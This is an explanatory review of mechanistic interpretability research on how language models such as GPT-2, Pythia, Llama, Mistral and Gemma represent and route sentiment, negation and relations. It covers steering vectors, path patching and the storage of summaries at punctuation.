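Ordinary positive and negative reviews differ in subject and vocabulary as well as in sentiment. To hold the subject fixed, Du and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o invent 300 everyday events, such as a restaurant changing the time of a reservation, each with a good outcome and a bad one. GPT-4o then described each outcome in eight styles, four defined by tone (formal, casual, enthusiastic and restrained) and four by audience (specialists, the general public, children and peers). In the formal complaint, the restaurant's notification was "inadequately communicated", while in the casual one "we got a confusing message". The researchers discarded faulty or incomplete sets, which left 3,536 texts (221 events × 8 styles × 2 outcomes).

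They ran the texts through three open models with seven or eight billion parameters: Meta's Llama 3, Mistral AI's Mistral and Google's Gemma. In every layer they recorded a vector h for each text, either by averaging over all its tokens or by taking the last token. For each event and style, they subtracted the negative version's vector from the positive version's:

Δ = h(x⁺) − h(x⁻)

Whatever contributes equally to both versions, such as the mention of a restaurant, cancels out. The shared direction B is the sum of these differences over all training events and styles, scaled to length 1:

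B = ΣΔ / ‖ΣΔ‖

This is the mean difference again, computed on matched pairs. Removing the part of one difference that lies along B leaves the residual:

R = Δ − (Δ·B) B

The researchers computed B from 155 events and tested it on 33 others. They kept the remaining 33 for tuning a later experiment.

### Why the averages agree and the individual texts do not

On the test events, the difference averaged over the four tones or the four audiences had a cosine similarity of 0.953 to 0.975 with B. In individual pairs, however, B accounted for only 17.2% to 30.1% of the squared length of Δ. The table gives medians across layers, with style in the last two columns.

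| Model | Vector | Alignment of averages (tone) | Share of squared length along B | Length left in R | Tone margin | Audience margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | all tokens | 0.962 | 0.188 | 0.899 | 0.170 | 0.049 |
| Mistral | all tokens | 0.965 | 0.180 | 0.904 | 0.220 | 0.201 |
| Gemma | all tokens | 0.968 | 0.172 | 0.909 | 0.114 | 0.144 |
| Llama | last token | 0.957 | 0.244 | 0.868 | 0.326 | 0.326 |
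| Mistral | last token | 0.953 | 0.192 | 0.898 | 0.352 | 0.284 |
| Gemma | last token | 0.975 | 0.301 | 0.833 | 0.356 | 0.280 |

B and R are perpendicular, so Pythagoras' theorem gives the length that remains:

‖R‖ / ‖Δ‖ = √(1 − share)

For the first row, the share is 0.188, so the part along B has √0.188 ≈ 0.43 of the length, and √0.812 ≈ 0.90 of the length remains without that part. A typical individual difference therefore points about 64 degrees away from B.

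Averaging explains how both results can hold. Suppose every difference has length 1, with 0.43 along B and 0.90 in other directions that are unrelated from one event to the next. Averaging 33 such differences preserves the 0.43 but shrinks the unrelated part by a factor of √33, to about 0.16. The average then has a cosine of 0.43 / √(0.43² + 0.16²) ≈ 0.94 with B. If the four versions of each event also varied independently, the cosine would be about 0.98. Llama's measured figure, 0.962, falls between the two. The averages should therefore align closely even if the shared direction accounts for less than a fifth of a typical difference's squared length.

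A share of 0.188 is still very large for one direction, because a random direction in Llama's 4,096-dimensional space would account for only about 0.0002 of the squared length. The other 81% is not necessarily sentiment. The two versions of an event also use different words and describe different facts (the customers had to wait, or they didn't), and these differences all contribute to Δ.

### Style in the residual

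Du and colleagues then tested whether the residual depends on style. They averaged the training residuals for each of the four tones and assigned each test residual to the nearest average. As a control, they shuffled the tone labels among the four versions of each event, which breaks the link between residual and tone without changing the texts. The margins in the table are the accuracy with the true labels minus the 95th percentile of the accuracy with shuffled labels. They range from 5 to 36 percentage points across the tone and audience tests.

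The part that depends on style also occupies few dimensions. Four averages can span at most three dimensions after their common mean is subtracted. For the last-token vectors, one dimension accounted for 67–82% of the variation among the averages, and two accounted for 90–95%. The researchers estimated these subspaces once from the training events and once from the test events. For every model, and for both tone and audience, the two estimates matched more closely than expected from 500 rounds of label shuffling.

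Differences in vocabulary may explain some of this. If a formal complaint uses "inadequately" where a casual one uses "confusing", the positive-minus-negative difference reflects different words in each style. Shuffling the labels cannot rule out this explanation, because the vocabulary varies with the label.

For the erasure test, the researchers removed the three-dimensional tone or audience subspace from the test residuals, left the part along B unchanged, and measured again how well the residuals separated by style. The scores fell to 46–64% of their original level. Removing a random three-dimensional subspace left them at 100%, but that is a weak control because three random dimensions out of thousands contain almost nothing. Removing the shuffled-label subspaces, a better comparison, left them at 97–99%. The test confirms where the style information is, but it can't show whether the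 model uses it, because the researchers worked on saved vectors and never ran the model with the subspace removed.

### Changing the tone and keeping the sentiment

The steering experiment did change a running model, Llama. The researchers asked Llama to write one sentence about a given event and outcome in a given tone, such as formal. As it wrote, they added a vector for a different tone, such as casual, to its layer-20 state. The added vector was large, 78% as long as the state itself. Its length was 50 times the typical size of one of the state's 4,096 coordinates.

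GPT-4o then compared each steered sentence with four controls, without knowing which was which. The controls were no intervention, a random direction, a wrong tone and the opposite tone. GPT-4o judged that the steered sentence matched the target tone better in 564 of 608 comparisons (92.8%). Claude Sonnet 5, an Anthropic model, judged the same pairs and preferred the steered sentence in 569. GPT-4o also judged that 150 of the 152 steered sentences (98.7%) kept the requested positive or negative outcome. The weakest result was for the restrained tone, where the steered sentences beat the wrong-tone control in 22 comparisons and lost in 9.

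Two smaller tests checked whether the results carried over. The formal–casual direction correctly ordered 18 of 20 pairs of human-written sentences, compared with about 10 for random directions. Steering sentences written for specialists towards a child-friendly style worked better than steering them along a random direction in 19 of 20 comparisons, though 5 of the 20 steered sentences had formatting flaws or similar defects.

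These results are weaker evidence about the residual than they seem, because the steering vectors do not come from it. The decoding and erasure tests use the difference between the positive and negative versions. To build a steering vector, the researchers averaged the positive and negative versions, which cancels that difference. They then compared the averages for different tones. The vector therefore captures how casual text differs from other text, regardless of sentiment. Steering with it shows that Llama's tone can change while its polarity stays the same, which is compatible with a single direction for polarity. The prompt also stated the outcome, so polarity was easy to preserve.

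Du and colleagues conclude that a single direction does not fully characterise sentiment representations. Their measurements support this well if a "sentiment representation" is everything that differs between a positive text and its negative counterpart. Du and colleagues have not tested the conclusion under a narrower definition that covers only what the model uses to classify a text as positive or negative. A direct test would patch R alone from the positive version into the negative one and see whether the model's classification changes.

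The data also limit the conclusions, because GPT-4o wrote all 3,536 texts and judged most of the steering results. The measured "casual" tone may partly be GPT-4o's idea of casual writing. One person checked a sample of 80 comparisons and found no errors. The steering tests cover only Llama and rely on AI judges, except on the human-written sentences.

### One axis or two?

So far "positive" and "negative" have been two ends of one line. A model could instead have one direction for positive sentiment and another for negative sentiment, with the apparent line being simply the difference between them. Tigges and colleagues argue that this distinction is not well defined, because they also found a direction for emotionally charged words of either kind. Call that direction x and the sentiment direction y. Then

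p = x + y

n = x − y

give a positive direction p and a negative direction n. One can equally start from p and n and recover x = (p + n)/2 and y = (p − n)/2. Both pairs describe the same plane, just as one can give a position on a map by northing and easting or by two diagonals.

The algebra does not make the second dimension unimportant, though. Take a text with an amount a of positive sentiment and an amount b of negative sentiment. Its vector is

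a p + b n = (a + b) x + (a − b) y

A review that praises the acting and condemns the script might have a = b = 3, which gives 6x and no y component. A bus timetable has a = b = 0. Both texts are at zero on the sentiment direction and differ only along x.

The film-review experiments could hardly have detected a role for x. Subtracting the average negative vector from the average positive one cancels x if the two groups of adjectives are about equally charged. The outcome measure would also miss x if a higher value raised the logits of "great" and "terrible" equally, because it records only the difference between them. To find out whether the model uses x, one could patch along x and record the two logits separately, alongside the logit of a neutral word such as "long".

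Sentiment may have more than two dimensions. Tigges and colleagues suspect their direction could split into more specific kinds of sentiment, and they wonder whether it is only the first principal component of several directions that different tasks use. The large residuals in Llama, Mistral and Gemma are consistent with this, but also with many other explanations.

### How "never" changes "fail"

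The word "fail" is negative, but "You never fail" is a compliment. A transformer's initial vector for "fail" does not reflect the word before it. If the sentiment direction tracks meaning in context, the vector's projection onto that direction should start negative and become more positive as attention heads add information from "never".

Tigges and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 small with 27 negation examples, including "You never fail. Don't doubt it." They compared the value at the negated word in the first layer with its value in the tenth and counted how often it changed sides:

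| Method for finding the direction | Values that changed sides | Median size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 100% | 86% |
| DAS | 96% | 107% |
| 2-means | 96% | 69% |
| Mean difference | 89% | 45% |
| PCA | 78% | 44% |

With 27 examples, these percentages correspond to 27, 26, 26, 24 and 21 changes, so the differences between the top three methods mean little. The overall result is still striking because the researchers fitted the directions to adjectives in a template without negation. The values at "fail" and "doubt" became positive within a few layers.

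The test would be stronger with a comparison set of the same words without negation, because some words might switch between positive and negative from the first layer to the tenth in any sentence, for instance if later layers shift all values in one direction. The measurements also do not show that the changed value at "fail" affects what GPT-2 writes next.

### Tracing "not hesitate"

Tigges and colleagues suspected that MLPs perform much of this computation. Each MLP neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. For most neurons in GPT-2 small, this vector is nearly perpendicular to the sentiment direction, but a few align with it unusually well, and several of those respond to combinations of words. L5N671 (layer 5, neuron 671) activates on negative words after contractions such as "didn't". L6N1237 activates on "but" after "not bad", and L6N828 activates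 on words like "however" after something negative.

The researchers traced the inputs to another of these neurons, L3N1605, which activates on "hesitate" after a negation. They compared "I would not hesitate" with "I would always hesitate" and worked out how much each earlier component contributed to the difference in the neuron's activation. The main contributors were heads L1H0, L3H10 and L3H11, and MLP 2.

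L1H0 attends from "hesitate" to the previous word if that word is "not", but not if it is "always", so it can bring information about the negation to the position of "hesitate". Only a few neurons in MLP 2 contributed much. One of them, L2N1154, activates on words such as "not", "no" and "don't". It also activates on "hesitate" in "I would always hesitate", but not in "I would not hesitate". L3N1605 receives this difference along with the output of the heads, and its output then moves the vector along the sentiment direction.

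This chain from a negation word to a change in sentiment is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from one verb, and Tigges and colleagues call these examples anecdotal. They did not disable L1H0 or L3N1605 to test whether "hesitate" would stay negative. The neuron may also handle only a small set of phrases, in which case GPT-2 would need many similar neurons, or a more general mechanism, for other negated words.

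In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a similar first step in two much larger models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Their prompts were factual, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". By layer 4 of Llama's 32, they could tell almost perfectly from the vector at the end of the negated phrase whether "not" had come before it. Attention heads around layer 14 then carried information about the phrase to the final position.

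The researchers considered two accounts of what those heads carry. The model might suppress words related to "amphibian", or it might construct a new concept, "not amphibian", that promotes words like "mammal". They multiplied the attention output by the unembedding matrix to see which words it promoted and demoted. When the prompt contained "not" and the concept of a gas, "solid" was among the promoted words. In more than 80% of the examples, an AI annotator found words related to the negated concept among the ten most promoted, and in more than 30% it found words related to the original concept among the most demoted. These counts are generous because a single related word in any one of nine layers was enough, but they suggest that construction plays the larger role.

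Attention heads in later layers often pushed Llama away from the right answer. Llama preferred the correct word in 95.2% of prompts without "not" and in 50.5% of prompts with it. Blocking these heads from bringing in information from most other positions raised the second figure to 67.8%, at the best choice of starting layer. A model can thus process "not" correctly in its middle layers and still give the wrong answer. If negated sentiment works the same way, a flipped value at "fail" would not guarantee that the model treats the sentence as praise.

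### Where does GPT-2 combine words with context?

Hatua (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2*, looked for the layers of GPT-2 small that handle negation, sarcasm and other effects of context on sentiment. The hypothesis was that early layers detect sentiment words and middle layers adjust their sentiment for context. To test this, Hatua wrote pairs of sentences that differed in a few words, patched values from one sentence into the other, one layer at a time, and measured the effect with a linear probe on the final layer. The probe classified 95% of held-out sentences correctly.

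Four hypotheses concerned single words. Swapping a sentiment word should have a measurable effect, and that effect should be strongest in layers 0 to 3 (of 0 to 11), concentrate at the word itself, and be similar in different sentences. Hatua reports support for all four. Across 2,000 pairs, patching had a larger effect at sentiment words than at other words. The effect also varied much less across contexts in the early layers (0.038) than in the later layers (0.356).

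The early peak is hard to interpret because these patches were at the position of the sentiment word. By the late layers, attention heads have already copied information from that word to later positions, so patching the word no longer changes what they copied. Patching at the word would therefore have its largest effect in early layers even if later layers did most of the processing.

Three further hypotheses concerned context, and Hatua tested them on 8,000 pairs:

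- **Middle-layer concentration.** Effects should peak in layers 4 to 8. Hatua rejects this because the effects of eight types of context peaked in layer 11 and the rest in layers 0 to 2.
- **Phenomenon specificity.** Different types of context should involve different layers. Hatua rejects this because 13 types had layers 9, 10 and 11 as their three most important layers.
- **Distributed processing.** Hatua rejects this because layers 8 to 11 accounted for 46% of the total effect, layers 4 to 7 for 39% and layers 0 to 3 for 15%.

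These findings conflict unless the two analyses used different measures, because types whose effects peaked in layers 0 to 2 cannot also have had layers 9 to 11 as their top three. The results refer to 15 types of context although the dataset has 14, probably because the comparison of conditional and actual statements appears in both the early and the late group. Hatua defines distributed processing in two opposite ways, first as effects that concentrate in specific layers and later as effects that spread across layers. The concentration in late layers fits the first definition but not the second.

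Several of the "contextual" pairs are also word swaps. One type replaces "incredible" with "abysmal", much as the single-word tests did, yet its effect peaks in layer 11 instead of the early layers. Even the sarcasm pairs replace one word of praise with a weaker one, such as "amazing" with "decent". A difference in where or how the patches were made could explain this reversal more easily than a difference between words and context.

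The probe makes a late peak particularly likely because a patch in layer 11 acts just before the probe reads its input. If the patch covers the position that the probe reads, it largely replaces the probe's input with that of the other sentence, so the probe's output should change whichever layers of GPT-2 combined the words with their context. An early patch at the same position has less effect because later heads can still bring in the original information from other words. This explanation is unconfirmed, since the study's description of the contextual tests does not specify the patched position.

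The probe's 95% overall accuracy also does not show that GPT-2 chooses its next word using the information the probe reads. Nor does it show that the probe is accurate on sarcasm or double negation, where GPT-2 itself may represent the sentiment wrongly. The study is reasonable evidence that patching different layers changes the sentiment readable from the final layer. Its stronger conclusion, that GPT-2 has a single late mechanism for most kinds of context, needs evidence from the model's own predictions.

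Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, did use those predictions and arrived at a different location. They patched the output of attention from an affirmative sentence into its negated version, at the last token before the word to be predicted. For that word t, their score was

log P(t | affirmative) − log P(t | negated)

The effect was strongest in layers 4 and 5, and heads L5H11 and L4H4 stood out. These layers are within the middle range that Hatua's study rejected, but the sentences were about abilities ("can jump", "cannot jump"), not sentiment.

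Al Mofael and colleagues' score is also difficult to interpret, because a model that understands negation can score positive. If t is "France", such a model should give it a lower probability after "Paris is not the capital of" than after "Paris is the capital of", which produces a positive score. Yet they count every positive value as a failure to understand negation, and by this standard GPT-2 failed on all their capital-city sentences. Disabling the selected heads raised the average score on their own sentences but lowered it slightly, from 0.762 to 0.755, on an outside set of negation examples. The heads seem to affect these predictions, but it is unclear whether they help GPT-2 understand negation.

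## How does a model turn sentiment words into a verdict?

In the film-review prompt "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is", GPT-2 small computes its verdict at the final "is", but the sentiment words "incredible" and "enjoyed" come earlier. Attention heads might copy the sentiment directly from those words to "is", or first gather it at some position in between. Ordinary activation patching has trouble distinguishing these possibilities because it shows that a head matters but not which later components use its output.

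### Path patching

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which traced the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, introduced a finer method called path patching. The experimenter chooses one head as the sender and either a later head or the final residual stream as the receiver. If the receiver is a head, the experimenter also chooses one of its three inputs: query, key or value. A head sets its attention weights by comparing the query from the current position with keys from earlier positions, then copies a weighted mix of the values from those positions.

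Suppose the sender is head 7.1 and the receiver is the value input of head 8.5. To measure how much the positive answer depends on the connection between them, the experimenter runs the model four times:

1. Run a negative version of the prompt, with "horrible" and "hated", and save the output of every head.
2. Run the positive prompt and save the same outputs.
3. Run the positive prompt again with every head held at its saved positive output, except 7.1, which gets its negative one. Let the MLPs recompute, and record the values that 8.5 would receive.
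4. Run the positive prompt a last time, give 8.5 the recorded values, and let everything after it run normally. The change in the logit difference measures the importance of the connection.

Holding the other heads fixed in the third run stops the signal from reaching head 8.5 through another head. The signal can still pass through an MLP, so an arrow in a circuit diagram may include MLP processing that the diagram doesn't show.

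A small network from Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, shows how this differs from patching a component's whole output. It has two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to a running total:

G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

As an invented example, let f₀ double its input and f₁ triple it. For x = 1, the output is 3·(2 + 1) + 2 + 1 = 12. If we replace the output of f₀ everywhere with its value for x = 0, the output falls to 3·(0 + 1) + 0 + 1 = 4. If we replace only the copy that goes to f₁, the output is 3·(0 + 1) + 2 + 1 = 6. So f₀ contributes 8 of the 12, 6 through f₁ and 2 directly. In a real model, the contributions rarely add up so neatly because the components are not linear.

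Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also extended the method to hypotheses about many paths at once. They feed a different input to every path that a hypothesis treats as unimportant and measure how much the output changes. They tested a well-known explanation of how two attention heads, working in sequence, continue a repeated phrase. On a scale where 0% is no better than assuming that the second head doesn't matter, the simplest version of the explanation scored 28.2% in a two-layer model, and a first refinement raised this to 48.6%. The refined explanation identified the right heads but still left out more than half of what they do.

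### Nine heads in GPT-2 small

Tigges and colleagues used path patching to trace the film-review circuit backwards from the answer. They began with the final residual stream as the receiver and kept every head whose patch reduced the logit difference by at least 5%, which left heads 8.5, 9.2, 10.1 and 10.4.

Next they looked at where these heads attended from the end of the prompt. They multiplied each attention weight by the length of the value vector at that position, since a head can put a large weight on a token and still copy almost nothing from it. Heads 10.1 and 10.4 attended mainly to the adjective and the verb. Head 8.5 attended mainly to the second "movie" (in "This movie is"), and head 9.2 attended to both that token and the sentiment words.

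The word "movie" has no sentiment of its own, so any sentiment at that position must have come from elsewhere. With 8.5 and 9.2 as receivers, path patching picked out heads 7.1 and 7.5, which attend from the second "movie" back to the adjective and the verb. Patching their output at "movie" shifted the logit difference by 7% and 4% respectively, and patching it at other positions had no such effect. Lower thresholds brought in three more heads, 6.4, 9.10 and 11.9. The complete circuit is:

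| Heads | What they do |
|---|---|
| 6.4, 7.1, 7.5 | Copy sentiment from the adjective and verb to the second "movie" |
| 8.5, 9.10 | Read it from "movie" at the final position |
| 9.2 | Reads both "movie" and the sentiment words at the final position |
| 10.1, 10.4, 11.9 | Read the sentiment words directly at the final position |

GPT-2 thus uses both routes. Tigges and colleagues call the indirect one the summarization motif, in which the model gathers sentiment at a token that has none of its own and later heads read it from there. The heads that write sentiment to "movie" are in layers 6 and 7, before the heads that read it in layers 8 and 9, as this route requires. Activation patching of the residual stream is consistent with this, since the vector at "movie" matters most in layers 8 and 9.

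The count of nine heads depends on the researchers' thresholds. Head 7.5, at 4%, would have failed the first round's 5% test, and an even lower threshold would probably have added more heads.

Hatua found a larger effect when patching sentiment words in the same model, as one would expect if several heads read those words directly. This is weak evidence about the indirect route, because averaging over all the words without sentiment can hide the effect of one important position, such as "movie".

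### Testing the circuit with the sentiment direction

Tigges and colleagues checked the circuit by patching all of it at the adjective and verb positions. Replacing only the values along the sentiment direction flipped the answer in 58.3% of cases and reduced the logit difference by 54.8%. Replacing the whole vectors flipped it in 97% of cases and reduced the logit difference by 75%.

The percentages probably measure how far the average logit difference moved from the original prompt's score towards the opposite prompt's score, which is how the researchers describe their baselines for such comparisons. If they measured the loss of the original value instead, a 75% loss would leave the average still favouring the original answer, even though nearly every answer flipped. On the scale between the two prompts' scores, the neutral point is at about 50%. Patching the sentiment direction moved the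 average just past neutral, which fits a flip rate of 58.3%, and patching everything moved it well past.

Near the neutral point, a slightly stronger patch could flip many more answers, so the logit difference is a better measure of the direction's share than the number of flips. One direction out of 768 produces 73% (54.8/75) of the effect that replacing the whole vectors has on the logit difference, and 60% of the effect on flips. This is good evidence that the circuit uses the direction the researchers fitted to adjectives, and that the direction is more than a convenient summary of the data.

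The rest of the effect comes from other directions, which the experiment doesn't identify. They could represent a second dimension of sentiment, or they could represent the particular word, if "boring" makes "bad" more likely for reasons that have little to do with how negative "boring" is.

The test also shows little about the two routes. Patching at the adjective and verb changes both what the direct readers receive and what the writers copy to "movie", so 97% of answers could flip even if the indirect route contributed almost nothing. The separate effects of 7% and 4% suggest that the indirect route contributes modestly on this prompt. The test doesn't measure the circuit's faithfulness either. Comparing these heads with nine others from the same layers would have helped to show how special they are.

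### Two people and one party

The indirect route matters more when Pythia-2.8b processes the party stories. In one story, John "hates parties, and avoids them whenever possible", while Mary loves them. The prompt ends with "John feels very", so the right answer is "nervous". In the matching prompt, the two people swap preferences. Both versions contain the same words of love and hate, so the model can't find the answer by counting positive and negative words and has to connect each preference with the right name.

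Tigges and colleagues found five heads (12.2, 14.4, 17.19, 20.10 and 22.5) with a large direct effect on the answer. From the final word, "very", these heads attended most to "feels" or to the repeated "John" just before "feels". From those two words, the strongest attention went to the comma after "John hates parties". Sentiment therefore seems to travel from the phrase to its comma, then to the repeated "John" or "feels", and then to "very".

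Heads 12.2, 14.4 and 20.10 take part in both of the later steps. A head operates at every position in parallel, so the same head can copy from the comma to "feels" and from "feels" to "very". It can read only what earlier layers wrote at "feels", so 14.4 can read what 12.2 wrote there. Head 17.19 reads only at the end and also attends to the full stops, and 22.5 attends almost exclusively to "feels". Of the heads that only bring information from the comma to the name and "feels", 12.17 was the most important. When the researchers patched the paths into 12.2 and 12.17, the paths from the commas mattered most.

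To compare the commas with the phrases before them, they patched the value vectors at one or the other while freezing attention. Without this precaution, changing the vector at a comma would also change its key, and the heads might then attend to a different token. The result would mix the effect of what the comma contains with the effect of where the heads look. Freezing the attention weights at their original values isolates the content. These were the changes in the logit difference:

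| Patched values | Change |
|---|---|
| Phrase and comma ("John hates parties,") | −75% |
| Phrase only, comma kept at its original value | −38% |
| Commas only | −37% |

Changing the commas has almost exactly the same effect as changing the phrases, although a comma by itself expresses no preference. The two effects add up to the combined one, so each carries its own share of the signal to the answer. If the comma were only a backup for the phrase, changing either alone should have done little. The remaining quarter may come from the second half of each sentence, where "avoids" and "joins" express the preference again.

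However, the attention weights would change in response to the new content in an ordinary run, and freezing them leaves out that effect. When the full set of stories required too much computation, the researchers used only the first 16, so small differences between these percentages mean little.

They also tested whether the model relies on punctuation more when the preference is further away. They ended each preference phrase with a full stop and inserted irrelevant text after it, such as "He has a red hat and wears it everywhere". They then divided the effect of patching the full stops by the effect of patching the phrases:

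| Irrelevant tokens after each phrase | Effect of full stops ÷ effect of phrases |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 18 | 0.92 |
| 22 | 1.15 |

With 22 tokens in between, the full stops have 15% more effect than the phrases. Tigges and colleagues suggest that summaries may become more important as models process longer texts, but 22 tokens is a very short distance to extrapolate from. The ratio between the two effects can also rise because the phrases lose influence while the full stops keep theirs. The first row is a reason not to generalise from the comma result, because without any inserted text the full stops have less than a third of the phrases' effect, while the commas in the previous experiment had as much effect as the phrases.

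### Commas in real reviews

Unlike real reviews, template sentences have punctuation in a fixed place, so Tigges and colleagues also tested Pythia-2.8b on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. They checked whether the model gave a higher probability to the positive or the negative label. They kept only reviews that contained at least one comma and that the model classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%.

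They then erased only the part of the activations that lay along the DAS sentiment direction. In a separate experiment, they replaced the entire vector at each comma with the average comma vector from the dataset.

| Intervention | Accuracy | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| Sentiment direction erased at every token, in every layer | 62% | 71% |
| Random directions erased at every token | over 99% | under 1% |
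| Sentiment direction erased at commas | 82% | 18% |
| Whole comma vector replaced by the average | 81% | 17% |

Guessing between two labels gives 50%, so the model started 50 points above chance. Erasing the direction everywhere cost 38 of those points, or 76%. Erasing it only at commas cost 18 points, or 36%. Since 18 is 47% of 38, Tigges and colleagues conclude that nearly half of the accuracy that depends on the sentiment direction depends on sentiment stored at commas. (This assumes that guessing really would score 50%. If the selected reviews were mostly positive, a model that always answered "positive" would do better.)

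The commas account for a smaller share of the total effect, about a quarter, when it is measured by logit difference. Erasing the direction at commas lowers the logit difference by 18%, and erasing it everywhere lowers it by 71%. An average loss of 18% can still change 18% of the answers if many reviews had a small logit difference to begin with, or if a minority depend heavily on their commas. "Between a quarter and a half, depending on the measure" would be a fairer summary than "nearly half".

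In the last two rows of the table, replacing the whole comma vector with the average comma vector does about as much damage as erasing the single sentiment direction. This suggests that most of the information the model uses from a particular comma in this task is its sentiment. The comparison doesn't test the comma's ordinary grammatical role, because the average vector keeps whatever all commas have in common.

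Erasing the direction everywhere leaves 29% of the logit difference, which must come from information outside the direction. As with the patched film reviews, one direction accounts for most but not all of the effect.

Random directions are a weak control for the comma result. They show that the choice of direction matters, but not that commas are special. Testing that would require erasing the sentiment direction at an equal number of other neutral tokens, such as "the" or "of". If this hurt the model's performance as much, the model would be spreading sentiment over all the tokens that follow a sentiment word, including commas.

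### What the circuits leave out

Choosing only reviews that the model classifies correctly gives a clean baseline but biases the sample. Accuracy starts at 100%, so the experiment can't show whether an intervention would correct some of the model's mistakes. The selection also excludes reviews that would show when the mechanism fails, probably including sarcastic ones whose commas store the wrong sentiment. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues treat the dataset as part of the definition of the behaviour, so on their view the comma result need not hold for another set of reviews.

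The larger gap is the MLPs, because Tigges and colleagues studied only attention heads and a few neurons that respond to negation. The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small shows how this can mislead. It too consists of heads, and in *Interpretability in the Wild*, disabling any single MLP after the first had little effect. But disabling all the later MLPs together took the logit difference from about 3.5 to −1.1, which reverses the answer. Sentiment might also depend on MLPs. The three writer heads may copy a raw signal to "movie" that an MLP must transform before head 8.5 can use it, and path patching would show that as a connection between two heads.

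Searching one head at a time can also miss backup heads. In the IOI task, disabling the three main name-copying heads reduced the logit difference by only 5% because backup heads compensated. Tigges and colleagues mention this kind of self-repair as a possible reason their accounts don't explain all of the model's performance.

The researchers did not attempt to trace the whole circuit in Pythia-2.8b. They identified heads that read from the commas, but did not fully work out which earlier heads and MLPs write sentiment there, or how the model keeps John's preference separate from Mary's. Some heads respond mainly when the phrases change and others mainly when the commas do, which suggests that the model may use separate components to read summaries. The evidence for summarization is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular procedure that produces it. It is also an open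 question whether another set of heads would explain the task as well.

### Punctuation as storage in other models

Later studies have looked for stored information at punctuation in other tasks. The closest is *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* by Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on short logic problems, such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" The models answered "true", "false" or "unknown" with 93–96% accuracy. The researchers then set the vectors at the full stops and the question mark to zero, one layer at a time, to test whether they were necessary for the answer. In the reverse test, they set all the other vectors to zero to test whether the punctuation was enough.

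In GPT-2, punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in 5 of 12 layers. In DeepSeek, it was both in only the first layer. In Gemma, it was sufficient in three layers but was not both necessary and sufficient in any.

Most of the GPT-2 result comes from the question mark, which is sufficient in the last five layers. In problems like the one about Harry, the question mark is also the last token. If the model produces its answer there, the information it needs must have reached that position by the late layers, whatever the token is. The full stops are better evidence because they were necessary in layers 0 to 4, before most of the computation, although they were not sufficient.

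Chauhan and colleagues also took the vector at the first full stop in one problem, inserted it into another, and asked about the fact that had come before the full stop in the first problem. In GPT-2, the success rate peaked at layer 4. In DeepSeek, it was about 20% in the early layers, jumped to around 60% at layer 4, and then fell. Swapping the words of the first sentence instead had a high success rate at the earliest layers, but the rate had dropped by layer 4. This looks very much like the summarization motif, in which information moves from the words to the full stop. Gemma showed almost no effect.

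The zeroing results are less reliable than the swaps. In layer 4 of GPT-2, the question mark alone was enough for high accuracy, yet the model failed when the researchers erased only the full stops and left the question mark intact. They suggest that the other words "dilute" the question mark, and accuracy did fall as they restored more of those words. But if extra information makes the model worse, a test with nearly everything set to zero is probably measuring an artificial state.

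Models can learn to store information from earlier text at punctuation if training requires it. *SepLLM* (2024) trained models in which each token could attend only to its near neighbours, the first tokens and separators such as punctuation marks. Information from further back had to pass through a separator, so the models had to condense each segment into its separator. Pythia was trained without this restriction, so its use of commas is a more interesting finding, but also one that needs more evidence.

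In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) trained a decoder to reconstruct the preceding text from the vectors of a single token in OPT, Phi and Llama models. Reconstruction worked best from punctuation and determiners such as "the", and worst from nouns. Because the decoder is an elaborate probe, these results show that the vectors contain information about the earlier text but don't establish that the models use it.

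To test whether models use punctuation, researchers deleted it from the input of four models. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell by 0.7 to 1.4 percentage points. On BABILong, where the relevant facts are scattered through up to 4,000 tokens of distracting text, it fell by 2.9 to 5.1 points. The larger loss on long texts agrees with the experiment on inserted text in the mood stories. But deleting punctuation also removes the boundaries between sentences, which alone could make scattered facts harder to find.

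These studies make it more plausible that models use the motif outside sentiment tasks, but the differences between GPT-2, DeepSeek and Gemma are evidence against it being universal. The result for determiners also makes the missing control in the treebank experiment a more serious problem. If "the" carries as much information about the earlier text as a comma does, erasing sentiment at every "the" might reduce Pythia-2.8b's accuracy as much as erasing it at the commas.

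## Can a single vector carry the relation "capital of"?

Before transformers, language software usually gave each word one fixed vector, the same in every sentence. In 2013, Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues described how subtracting one such vector from another can isolate the relation between two words. France is to Paris as Italy is to Rome, and the vectors follow the analogy roughly:

v(Paris) − v(France) + v(Italy) ≈ v(Rome)

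The vector for Paris minus the vector for France therefore represents "capital of", and can be added to the vectors for other countries. It is less obvious that this should work in a transformer, where the vector for "Italy" changes from layer to layer and depends on the words before it. In 2023, three research groups nevertheless found simple stand-ins for the relation inside transformers, all using the Country-Capital task.

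### From "Poland" to "Warsaw"

In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) tested GPT-2 in four sizes, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J and the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM. Each prompt contained one solved example, such as Somalia and Mogadishu, followed by a question about another country's capital. The full set covered 248 countries and territories. After each layer, the researchers multiplied the residual-stream vector at the final position by the unembedding matrix, as if that layer were the model's last, and recorded the highest-scoring word.

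GPT-2 Medium has 24 layers, numbered 0 to 23. When the question is about Poland, the top word is meaningless in the early layers, "Poland" from layer 15 to layer 18, and "Warsaw" from layer 19 onwards. On average, the other models also promote the country first and then replace it with the capital, and the pattern is clearer in the larger ones. The switch usually comes about two-thirds of the way through the network, somewhat earlier than in the Polish example.

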